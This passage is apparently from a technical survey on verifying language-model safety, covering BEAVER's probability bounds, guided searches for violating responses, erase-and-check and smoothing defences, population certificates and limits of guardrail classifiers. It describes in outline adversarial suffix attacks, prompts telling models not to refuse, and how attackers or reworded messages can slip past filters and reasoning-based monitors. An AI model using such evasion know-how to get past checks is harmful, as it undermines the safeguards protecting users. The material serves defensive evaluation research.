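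Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, deal with the problem by also reporting the discarded probability. They prove that the true probability lies between the computed value and the sum of that value and the discarded probability. They tested, among other systems, a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps for a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. A version trained on 15 percent of the data got every test part right, yet on average 9.3 percent of its probability went to branches below the cut-off. The average was 2.6 percent for a version trained on 70 percent of the data.

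One requirement was that the model never plan a finishing operation before the part has its basic shape. None of the paths that the tool kept for these two versions broke this rule. But 9.3 percent of the less-trained version's probability was unexplored, so its average risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.093. Spieker and colleagues can narrow such a range by reopening the most probable discarded branches. Five rounds of this lowered the median unexplored share from 4.8 to 3.5 percent for a version trained on 30 percent of the data. For a version trained on 1 percent, which spreads its probability over many plans, the median fell only from 92.9 to 91.9 percent.

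### Looking for violations on purpose

Someone who only wants to show that a model can misbehave doesn't need to account for the unexplored part. The violating responses found so far already give a bound:

Σ μ(y | p) over the violating responses y found ≤ v(p).

This is true whatever method directs the search, so Nazeri and colleagues use an unreliable guide to direct it. If the guide is wrong, the search finds fewer violations and the bound is weaker but still correct.

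Their guide comes from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads a text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from a model without safety restrictions. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction d that points from harmless to harmful. The search then gives each partial response y the score

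μ(y | p) × ( b / length(y) + Σ cos(d, r(y)) ),

where r(y) contains the activations at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. The cosine is high when the activations point in the direction d. The constant b gives short texts a chance before they show any sign of harm.

The search repeatedly takes the text with the highest score, runs one forward pass and extends the text with each of the K most likely next tokens. Whenever the oracle rejects one of the new texts, the search adds that text's probability to the bound and stops extending it. This assumes that later text cannot undo the violation, as the second section described. Half of the budget goes to this search, and the other half to completing the most promising texts with their most likely tokens.

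Nazeri and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on prompts that ask for help with dangerous or criminal acts. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no violations, so its lower bound on the probability of a violation was zero in every case. The guided search found a positive lower bound in nearly every case. At temperature 1, with the ten most likely tokens at each step, this bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for one prompt to Phi-4 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for one prompt to Llama.

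The first of these bounds adds little, because softmax already implies that practically any text is possible. The second means that at least one response in about 2.4 million is a violation, which could matter for a widely used model. But the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the same prompt was 0.052, about 100,000 times as high, so the true risk remains very uncertain. In three of the four experiments, the oracle was a list of three forbidden terms, so it would also have rejected a warning that mentioned one of them.

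The responses the search finds may be more useful than the bounds. Nazeri and colleagues suggest training the model against the violations. In one experiment, the search found a low-probability token that was consistently among the ten most likely and led the model to a harmful response whenever it appeared. A developer would be unlikely to find this pattern by sampling.

### Bounds from both sides

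A lower bound on the risk can show that a prompt is unsafe, but never that it is safe. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes both bounds. It works as follows:

1. Start with the empty response as the only unresolved text. Its probability is 1.
2. Take the unresolved text with the highest probability.
3. If the text is a complete response, ask the oracle whether it is safe or violating. If it is incomplete, run one forward pass and replace the text with all its continuations by one token.
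4. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or until the budget runs out.

The lower bound on the probability of a safe response is the total probability of the responses found safe so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those found violating. In the example, BEAVER would follow the branch of 0.70 first, find the safe response and raise the lower bound from 0 to 0.70. It would then split the branch of 0.20. The violating response lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.85, which is already enough to show that the prompt fails the 0.9 requirement. The last safe response raises the lower bound to 0.75. With ε = 0.01, BEAVER would stop there.

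A short proof shows that the bounds are sound. Every complete response either has a verdict or belongs to exactly one unresolved text. The lower bound can't be too high because it counts only responses that the oracle has accepted, and the upper bound can't be too low because it treats everything unresolved as safe. Splitting a text into its continuations changes neither bound, because the parts add up to the whole, and each new verdict raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. The user can therefore stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

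Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that, for any tolerance ε, expanding the most probable text first takes the fewest forward passes possible for a verifier that starts from the empty response and expands one text per pass. Any such verifier must expand every incomplete text whose probability exceeds ε, since otherwise that text would remain unresolved. BEAVER expands exactly those texts. It can reach them all without expanding a less probable text, because the beginning of a text is always at least as probable as the text itself.

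The theorem concerns resolving the tree to a tolerance, not deciding as soon as possible whether a prompt is risky. A search that targets violations could in principle make that decision faster, but Wadhwa and colleagues found little benefit in practice. They tried one rule that favours parts of the tree where it has already found violations, and another that picks texts at random in proportion to their probability. These rules used 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes and changed the number of risky prompts by at most two out of 300.

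They also rebuilt Nazeri and colleagues' guided search and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the same budget as BEAVER. On the toxicity task with Gemma-3-12B, the guided search proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47 risky. The comparison favors BEAVER because these prompts often provoke violations, and the guided search was designed for rare ones. The guided search also has to run the model on up to K continuations at each step to score them.

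Two shortcuts make BEAVER practical. The first limits how many tokens it considers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, even one expansion adds a great many texts, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step. It adds the probability of the others to the upper bound, which keeps the bounds sound for the full model. The second shortcut is to check unfinished responses, which works if later text cannot undo a violation. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes computer commands and must not use commands that delete files or change permissions. Checking only complete responses puts the probability of a safe response between 0.58 and 0.91, which doesn't settle whether it reaches a threshold of 0.9. Rejecting forbidden commands as soon as they appear lowers the upper bound to 0.83, below the threshold, and saves three forward passes.

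### Results for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task:

- Privacy. The prompt lists five people with their email addresses and then names a sixth person. A response of up to 16 tokens is a violation if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the emails of the company Enron, which are public.
- Insecure code. The prompt contains a program that stops just before a line known to be insecure. A continuation of up to 32 tokens is a violation if the code then matches a known insecure pattern.
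- Toxicity. The prompt is the beginning of a sentence. A continuation of up to 32 tokens is a violation if a classifier gives any part of it, counted from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a safe response is below 0.9, and safe otherwise. It remains open if the bounds on this probability lie on either side of 0.9. Each entry in the table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

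| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Larger models were not consistently safer: the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, had more risky prompts on insecure code than any other model, and the smallest, Qwen3-4B, had the fewest on toxicity. A model's result on one task also did not reliably predict its results on the others. Although Qwen3-4B did best on toxicity, it had almost as many risky prompts on insecure code as Gemma-3-12B.

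The high numbers do not describe ordinary use, because every prompt includes instructions that push the model towards a violation, such as telling it not to refuse. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled these combinations at random from a larger set so that they could also draw statistical conclusions about the whole set. The privacy oracle counts any address on the list, whether or not the model memorised it. A model could guess some addresses from a person's name and the pattern in the five examples.

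Privacy was the easiest task to verify. It took about 19 forward passes and 3.5 seconds per prompt, because a model that has to complete an email address usually has only a few likely answers. Insecure code took about 1,140 passes and 133 seconds. Toxicity took about 540 passes and 123 seconds, most of which the classifier spent scoring each new text. With 32 prompts running in parallel, a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model.

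On privacy, the sampling verifier used about 13 times as many forward passes as BEAVER to reach nearly the same verdicts. On toxicity, BEAVER proved that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky, with less than a quarter of the passes. Sampling did worse there because toxic text comes in many variants. Each sample reveals the exact probability of only one of them, and that probability is usually tiny.

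This baseline requires certainty, however, and an evaluator who accepts 95 percent confidence needs far fewer samples. If 7 out of 10 responses to a prompt are toxic, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk lies above 0.34, well over the limit of 0.1. Ten responses of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER needed an average of 595 on toxicity with Gemma-3-12B. For prompts that fail this often, sampling with a confidence interval may take less computation than BEAVER.

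BEAVER's theorem also assumes fixed probabilities, but the software that runs a large model can return slightly different ones each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the verification, the verdict changed for 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts. These prompts were probably close to the threshold, so reporting the bounds with each verdict would help users see which verdicts might change.

### When the reasoning complies and the answer does not

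Many recent models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people often read it to judge whether the model is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the answer follows this reasoning in two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. For each task, they sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts, then ran BEAVER on the possible answers after each chain.

On toxicity, when the chain included a decision to refuse, the answer was provably risky in only 6 of 103 cases for the DeepSeek model and 9 of 301 for the Qwen model. On insecure code, the chain was a much less reliable guide to whether the answer was risky. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the answer was still provably risky in 11 of 49 cases for DeepSeek and 80 of 164 for Qwen.

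The experiment shows that a check on the reasoning can miss a violation that a check on the answers would catch. Its figures do not show that the models planned one thing and did another, because the drafts that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected were incomplete.

It also revealed a weakness of BEAVER, which could prove the answer safe in only 1 of 301 cases after the Qwen model had decided to refuse. The method has the most trouble with a safe model that varies its wording. Such a model can phrase a refusal in very many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the total probability stays unresolved.

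BEAVER also cannot cover the chains, because they are far too long to enumerate. Its bounds hold only for the answer after one chain. For the DeepSeek model, 7 of the 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so any conclusion about a prompt as a whole depends on how well the 50 sampled chains represent the rest.

### How far the bounds reach

BEAVER needs the probability of every likely next token. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally do not provide these probabilities, so the developer of a closed model has to run the verification itself. Outsiders can verify models with public weights.

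Response length is a more serious restriction, because the tests cover at most 32 tokens and chatbots often write hundreds or thousands. If later text cannot undo a violation, as with the toxicity oracle, a proof that a prompt is risky remains valid for longer responses. A proof that a prompt is safe does not extend to longer responses, since the model may write something toxic after the 32nd token.

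Even within 32 tokens, the bounds are often loose. On toxicity, the average distance between them was 0.22 to 0.39, depending on the model. Lowering the tolerance helps only slowly, as tests with Qwen3-4B on insecure code show:

| Tolerance ε | Forward passes per prompt | Average distance between the bounds | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
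| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each row takes about five times as many passes as the one before and reduces the distance by a little over a third. If this trend continued, reducing the distance to 0.001 would take more than 100 billion passes per prompt. The chatbot in the second section had to keep its risk below δ = 0.001, which BEAVER cannot yet prove unless the model has very few likely responses. In the main experiments, even a "safe" prompt could have a violation rate of up to 10 percent.

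The main results hold for ordinary sampling at temperature 1, but a product may use other settings. BEAVER can verify those directly, usually more easily, because stricter settings concentrate the probability on fewer responses. With a temperature of 0.7, sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.8, the average distance between the bounds on insecure code fell to 0.011, and only 9 of the 300 prompts stayed open. Under greedy decoding, verification took about 27 passes and left no prompt open. The number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85, so the results at temperature 1 can't be assumed to hold under other settings.

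Finally, each bound applies to one exact prompt. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their sentence opening with synonyms and found that "athlete" and "champ" made male-gendered continuations much more likely than "contestant" and "jock" did. If a user rewords a question slightly, the verifier therefore has to search a new tree from the start.

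## Guarantees over prompts that nobody has tried

Each of BEAVER's bounds holds for one exact prompt, but most prompts users type will be new to the developer. To prove anything about those prompts, a verifier needs a description of a set too large to list. Researchers have described such sets by the edits an attacker may make to a known prompt, by a random process that generates prompts, and by a region of a network's internal values.

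| Description of the set | What "for all" ranges over | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded edits | Every way of adding up to d tokens to a harmful prompt that a filter already recognises | Harmful prompts that the filter misses, including rewordings |
| Random process | No individual prompt, because the claim is about a share or an average | Which prompts fail, and anything the process never generates |
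| Internal region | Every list of internal values in the region, whether or not any text produces it | Texts whose internal values lie outside the region |

### Undoing what an attacker added

By 2023, attackers could automatically generate strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels any text harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

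The proof is short. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens. At some point the procedure removes exactly as many tokens as α contains, and what remains is P itself. The filter flags P, so the procedure flags P + α:

filter(P) = 1 and |α| ≤ d ⇒ erase-and-check(P + α) = 1.

This argument does not depend on how the filter works, so the filter can be a network of any size. With d = 20, the procedure runs the filter 21 times and covers all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings.

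Because of the first condition, the guarantee covers every string α, but only for harmful prompts P that the filter recognises without an attack. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92 percent on 520 harmful prompts when they asked the language model Llama 2 to act as the filter, and 100 percent on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a small classifier they had trained for the task. For comparison, they cite an attack that used 20 extra tokens to reduce the share of harmful prompts GPT-3.5 handled correctly to as low as 16 percent.

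An attacker who rewrites the request instead of adding to it creates a different P, and the proof helps only if the filter also detects the new P.

### The price of covering more edits

Attackers can also add tokens in the middle of a prompt. The same argument works if the procedure tries removing every set of tokens that the attacker could have added, but the number of versions grows quickly. For a prompt that arrives with 50 tokens, the numbers are:

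| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 20,876 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | about 18 million |

The figure for three separate tokens is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600, the number of ways to remove none, one, two or three of 50 tokens. In tests with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for up to two separate tokens to 28 seconds for up to six.

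Every extra version is also another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would flag about 2 percent of harmless prompts, and checking 20,876 would flag practically all of them. Removing words can also make a harmless request harmful, such as removing "not" from "How do I not offend my neighbour?" Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, after which it labelled at least 98 percent of safe prompts correctly in nearly every setting. Llama 2, which had no such training, got 97 percent right when the procedure removed tokens only from the end, but did worse when it removed blocks from anywhere. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts for these tests, and real users' prompts may be harder to classify.

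These error rates matter because the certificate covers only harmful prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have a certified detection rate of 100 percent, just as a model that refuses every request would satisfy every prohibition.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only some of the versions. Checking a random 30 percent caught more than 90 percent of the attacks they generated, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. But this gives up the guarantee, because the one version that equals P may be skipped.

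### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing, a technique that researchers first used for images, can also handle an attacker who replaces tokens. The defender makes many random copies of the prompt, runs the filter on each, and goes with the majority. One simple version works on a 50-token prompt by keeping 10 random tokens in each copy and hiding the other 40. If an attacker replaces two tokens, only the copies that keep at least one of them change. The share of copies that keep neither is

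(40 × 39) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.64,

so the attacker can change at most about 36 percent of the votes. If 90 percent of the copies of the original prompt voted "harmful", at least 53 percent still do, and the majority stands. "For all" here ranges over every replacement of any two tokens. In practice the defender can run only a sample of the copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

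Kumar and colleagues report that erase-and-check gives much better guarantees against added text than smoothing does. It can flag a prompt if just one version of it is judged harmful, whereas smoothing needs a majority. One version is enough because an attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful, so only the harmful label needs protection.

Later work has tried to extend such guarantees from single prompts to conversations. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the assumption that each turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever has happened so far and whichever permitted message the attacker sends. All k turns then stay safe with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.08 after 50, and a developer who needs at least 0.9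 can certify only two turns.

To get a better bound, Liu and colleagues replace p with β, a lower limit on the probability that a turn leaves the conversation both safe and at some distance from unsafe states. Every turn that meets both conditions is also a safe turn, so a valid β can exceed p only if p underestimates the worst-case probability of staying safe. They estimate β by sampling, which doesn't establish that it holds in every state a conversation can reach.

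The permitted messages are also very limited, since each must lie within a few character edits of a reference message (five in the main tests). In experiments with six models, including GPT-4o, conversations stayed safe more often than the bounds required, even when the attacker escalated gradually over several turns. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover such attacks.

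### A share of a population

A random process can generate prompts that are not edits of one another. Wadhwa and colleagues used one to test BEAVER. Each prompt combines a request with a system prompt that pressures the model to comply. A program builds each system prompt from a short description of a role for the model and, after each sentence, inserts each of 20 or 32 extra instructions with 5 percent probability. This gave populations of 10,000 prompts for privacy, 4,096 for insecure code and 5,000 for toxicity.

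The 300 prompts per task in the previous section are random samples from these populations. A prompt is again "risky" if the model violates the rule with a probability above 10 percent. BEAVER checks each sampled prompt without using statistics, and the Clopper–Pearson method uses the number of risky prompts to calculate a limit on the risky share of the whole population. The table gives the lower limits at 95 percent confidence.

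| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

The paper's introduction gives 42 percent as the minimum share of risky prompts for all models on all tasks, but its results support this only for privacy. The true shares may be higher, because prompts that BEAVER could not settle count as not risky.

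The method behind these risk certificates can also certify safety. BEAVER proved 147 of Qwen3-4B's 300 privacy prompts safe and left none undecided, so at least 43.2 percent of that population is safe, again with 95 percent confidence. This bound has the form Pr[v(p) ≤ δ] ≥ 1 − β from the second section, with δ = 0.1 and β = 0.568. A better model could get a much stronger certificate from fewer prompts. If BEAVER proved all of 72 random prompts safe, we could conclude with the same confidence that at least 95 percent of the population is safe.

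Sampling isn't necessary for populations this small. A set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes, so all 4,096 prompts for insecure code would take less than six hours and leave no statistical uncertainty about the prompts. Sampling becomes essential when the process can generate billions of prompts.

### Programs that write prompts

The Clopper–Pearson method assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, and a small programming mistake can break this assumption. If a script picks one role at random and then reuses it for all 300 prompts, the results look like 300 independent samples but cover only one role.

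Chaudhary and colleagues designed the specification language Lumos to prevent such mistakes. The user stores parts of prompts in a graph, where each node holds something like a concept or a question and edges join related nodes. A Lumos program picks a random part of the graph and inserts it into a text template. It can also call another tool to turn the result into an image. Lumos draws each prompt independently, and users can change the distribution without rewriting the statistical part.

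Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test vision-language models, which read images and text, as driving assistants. For right turns in the rain, they certified that Qwen-VL gives a safe response at most 10 percent of the time. The sampled scenes also show how models fail. In one, Llava recommended driving ahead although road barriers were dangerously close to the car.

They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing a private email address under a distribution of adversarial prompts. The 45.2 percent in the table is instead the share of prompts whose risk exceeds 10 percent.

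The approach extends to conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, built a graph of questions related to weapons, cybercrime and other illegal acts, with edges between questions of similar meaning. A random walk on the graph gives a sequence of questions. The researchers put the questions to a model one after another, and a judge model checks whether any reply gives away dangerous information. The quantity they bound is

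Pr(at least one reply in the conversation is catastrophic), for a random sequence of questions.

They chose a probability because they expect every language model to have some conversation that leads to a catastrophic reply. Asking whether one exists would then give the same answer for every model and could not be used to compare them.

A benchmark of 20 fixed conversations with five questions each can reveal at most 20 failures. The same 100 questions can form up to 10¹⁰ sequences of five. If the certified interval is 0.4 to 0.6, Wang and colleagues conclude that at least 40 percent of all sequences can cause a catastrophe. That conclusion holds if every sequence is equally likely, but under an uneven distribution, a few common sequences could account for most of the risk.

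Among the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest risk, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest. For the worst model, the certified lower bound on its risk reached 70 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe current models.

### An opponent does not draw at random

Suppose a company certifies that at most 0.1 percent of the prompts in a population of 10,000, or ten prompts, cause a violation. A user who picks a prompt at random is unlikely to see a violation, but an attacker who finds a bad prompt can send it repeatedly or post it online for others to use.

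How far a certificate carries over depends on how different the real prompts are from the assumed ones. Let D be the distribution in the certificate and D′ the one that the model actually faces. If no prompt is more than c times as likely under D′ as under D, then

Pr(violation under D′) ≤ c × Pr(violation under D).

With c = 10, the company's limit of 0.1 percent becomes 1 percent, which may still be acceptable. An attacker who always sends the same prompt makes that prompt 10,000 times as likely as it was under an even distribution. The limit is then 1,000 percent, which rules out nothing. If D never generates the prompt, no value of c is large enough.

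A certificate of risk gives a lower bound, which remains informative when there is an attacker, while an upper bound may not. At least 42.6 percent of the privacy prompts are risky for Gemma-3-12B, so an attacker who only draws from that population has about a 94 percent chance of finding a risky prompt within five attempts, and a more skilful attacker can do better.

One response is to make the random process behave more like an attacker. In one of the distributions that Wang and colleagues use, the next question tends to move closer to the harmful goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused. This is more realistic than a fixed list of questions, but the certified interval still covers only one strategy with fixed settings. It may not hold for an attacker who learns from each failed attempt.

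### When a bound on the average looks like a bound on each prompt

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, present a statistical guarantee that appears to avoid part of this problem. Their system checks a response claim by claim while the model writes it, and when a guardrail model flags a claim, the system deletes it and has the model try again. The guardrail model also gives the response a risk score R between 0 and 1. From the average score on a set of calibration prompts, they compute a limit r and state that

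Pr( R(x) ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(x) is the score of the response to a prompt x. Read literally, this means that the response to a new prompt will very probably have a score below r.

The proof does not support that reading. Suppose the score is 0 for nine prompts in ten and 1 for the tenth. The average is 0.1, and with many calibration prompts r will be only slightly higher. A new prompt then exceeds r with probability 0.1, which contradicts that reading for δ = 0.05. The inequalities that Kang and colleagues use bound averages, so they show that, with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration prompts, the average score over the distribution those prompts came from is at most r.

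That result is still useful, and the experiments are consistent with it. In tests with jailbreak attempts on two Llama models, every setting certified for an average risk of 0.10 stayed below that level. But a bound on average risk still allows a small share of prompts to fail every time, and the guardrail model's errors carry over into the score. Kang and colleagues also note that new attack strategies or a change in what users ask could invalidate the bound.

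### Drawing the region inside a classifier

A region of internal values could in principle cover both the rewordings that edits to a prompt leave out and an opponent's choices, which a random process doesn't cover. If a network represents messages with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, a region around the lists for known harmful messages should also contain new harmful messages, however someone phrases them.

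Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply this idea to guardrail classifiers, the networks that companies use to screen messages to and from a chatbot. Such a classifier first runs a transformer, which turns the whole message into a list of numbers x₁ … x_d. Its last step combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

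The classifier flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues collect the lists for 10,000 harmful messages and draw a box around them, so that each xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. They aim to prove that every point in the box has a score above τ.

Because σ always increases, the lowest score occurs where the weighted sum is lowest. The interval rule from the section on single passes gives that minimum:

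z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The minimum lies at one corner of the box. If the score at that corner exceeds τ, the property holds for the whole box, and otherwise the corner is a counterexample. This check is exact and takes a single pass through the weights, without branch and bound.

Suppose there are two internal values with weights 1 and 2, a bias of −1, and a box in which x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The worst corner is (1, 0), where

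z_min = 1·1 + 2·0 − 1 = 0.

The score there is σ(0) = 0.5, so the classifier fails the property for a threshold of 0.6.

### What a failing corner means

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise harmful messages, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on toxic text. For each classifier, they tried a single box around all the examples and a set of smaller boxes around clusters of similar examples. They also tried two thresholds, a balanced one and a stricter one that flags more messages (for Llama the two were the same). Every box specification failed, even for the Llama classifier, which had detected all 100 harmful messages in an ordinary test.

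A failing corner may not correspond to any message. In the example above, the box could have come from just two harmful messages, at (1, 1) and (2, 0). Their scores are 0.88 and 0.73, so the classifier flags both at a threshold of 0.6. The corner (1, 0) fails only because it combines the lowest x₁ of one message with the lowest x₂ of the other. In a real classifier, the worst corner combines the least favourable values of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Kezins and colleagues reduce the problem by rotating the box to fit the examples more tightly. They still cannot turn a corner back into text to see whether any message produces it.

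They reply to this objection with a follow-up analysis, in which they ran the classifiers on the messages they had used to build the boxes. Some of these known harmful messages scored far below the thresholds:

| Classifier | Stricter threshold | Balanced threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.070 |

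Kezins and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect real errors, not just loose boxes. The scores do show that all three classifiers miss some harmful messages, but an ordinary test was enough to find those misses. The single box contains all 10,000 messages, so it is certain to fail once the classifier misses one of them, and the calculation adds no new information. The conclusion is weaker for the smaller boxes, because clustering can leave unusual messages out of every cluster. The missed messages may therefore lie outside all the smaller boxes, whose failures could still come from corners that match no text.

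### How much harm the boxes contain

Even a successful proof would cover only harmful messages that fall inside the box. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 messages and counted how many of 100 new harmful ones fell inside. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83 percent, but the one for Llama contained only 23 percent. Using several smaller boxes raised Llama's share to 28 percent at most.

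The number of dimensions explains part of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B represents a message as 4,096 numbers. A new message of the same kind as the 9,900 earlier ones has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside their range in any given direction. If the directions were independent, more than half of all such messages would fall outside the box in at least one of them. A larger box would contain more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones and more empty space.

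GPT-2's box has the opposite fault. It contains most new harmful messages but also many benign ones, so its precision was only 56 percent. A good classifier should give the benign messages a low score and therefore fail this specification.

Instead of boxes, Kezins and colleagues fit Gaussian distributions (bell curves) to the internal values of the harmful messages. The weighted sum z then also follows a bell curve, or a mixture of several, so they can calculate exactly what share of it lies above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. If z has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5 (which corresponds to z = 0), the share is 84 percent. The table compares the certified coverage with the share of 100 real harmful messages that each classifier detected at the balanced threshold.

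| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, stricter threshold | Real messages detected, balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86% |

The coverage figures are exact for the fitted curves, but they don't match the detection rates well. BERT detected 86 percent of the real messages, but its certified coverage was only 55 percent. At the stricter threshold of 0.13 its coverage was 100 percent, yet at least one of the 10,000 messages scored 0.070, so the curves evidently fit poorly in places. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations between the internal values, because there were too few examples to estimate them. Running the classifier on random harmful messages and counting how many it flags would give a more direct estimate, with a confidence interval and no assumption about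 the shape of the distribution.

Finding a region that corresponds to harm is harder than making the box property true. A developer could make the proof trivial by adding a rule that flags every message whose internal values fall inside the box, which would take about as little computation as the score. But the rule would flag many harmless messages with GPT-2's box, and most new harmful messages would still fall outside Llama's.

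As with the competition's sentence classifiers, the calculation covers only the last step, and not the transformer that first maps each message to a point. An attacker can therefore look for a harmful message whose point is outside the box.

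## Dividing the proof among the parts of a system

A guardrail classifier is usually one part of a larger system. A company's email assistant, for instance, might consist of a language model that drafts messages, a filter that checks the drafts and a mail program that sends them. The whole system may be too large for any verifier even when some of its parts are not. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to combine proofs about the parts. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli.

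### The basic rule

A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. In the notation of *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that component M ensures P whenever the rest of the system satisfies A. For two components, the basic rule is

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

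The word "true" means that M₂ needs no assumption.

Suppose no email may leave the company. The mail program sends each message only to the addresses that the language model lists, so no email leaves if every listed address belongs to an employee. The model meets that condition if its decoding program lets it choose addresses only from the staff directory. The proof about the mail program doesn't involve the model's weights, so it stays valid if the company switches to another model with the same guarantee.

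*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this rule sound and complete for communicating programs. Completeness means that if the whole system satisfies P, some assumption A makes the rule work. The completeness proof takes A to be the entire behaviour of M₂. That choice saves no effort, because the proof about M₁ must then cover everything M₂ can do. A useful assumption leaves out almost everything about M₂ and keeps the one fact needed for the proof about M₁.

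### When two parts rely on each other

Suppose two AI agents exchange messages, and neither should ever reveal a password. Each agent's contract requires its messages to contain no password as long as the other's contain none. Both agents can reveal a password without breaking these contracts, because each agent's leak makes the other's assumption false.

Circular assumptions are safe if each guarantee depends only on earlier steps. Suppose each agent's message at step t + 1 is free of passwords whenever all messages up to step t were. If the first messages contain no password, then by induction no later message does either. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites work from 1981 that used induction over time to justify circular rules. The argument fails if each agent's message can depend on the other's message from the same step.

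Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, find inductive invariants by giving each component a contract and looking for a condition that the component's own steps preserve. Together, these local conditions form an inductive invariant of the whole system. Dardik and Kang used this method, partly by hand, to find an invariant for a database protocol used at MongoDB that they say is beyond all existing automatic tools. Their components are ordinary programs with exact definitions and contain no neural networks.

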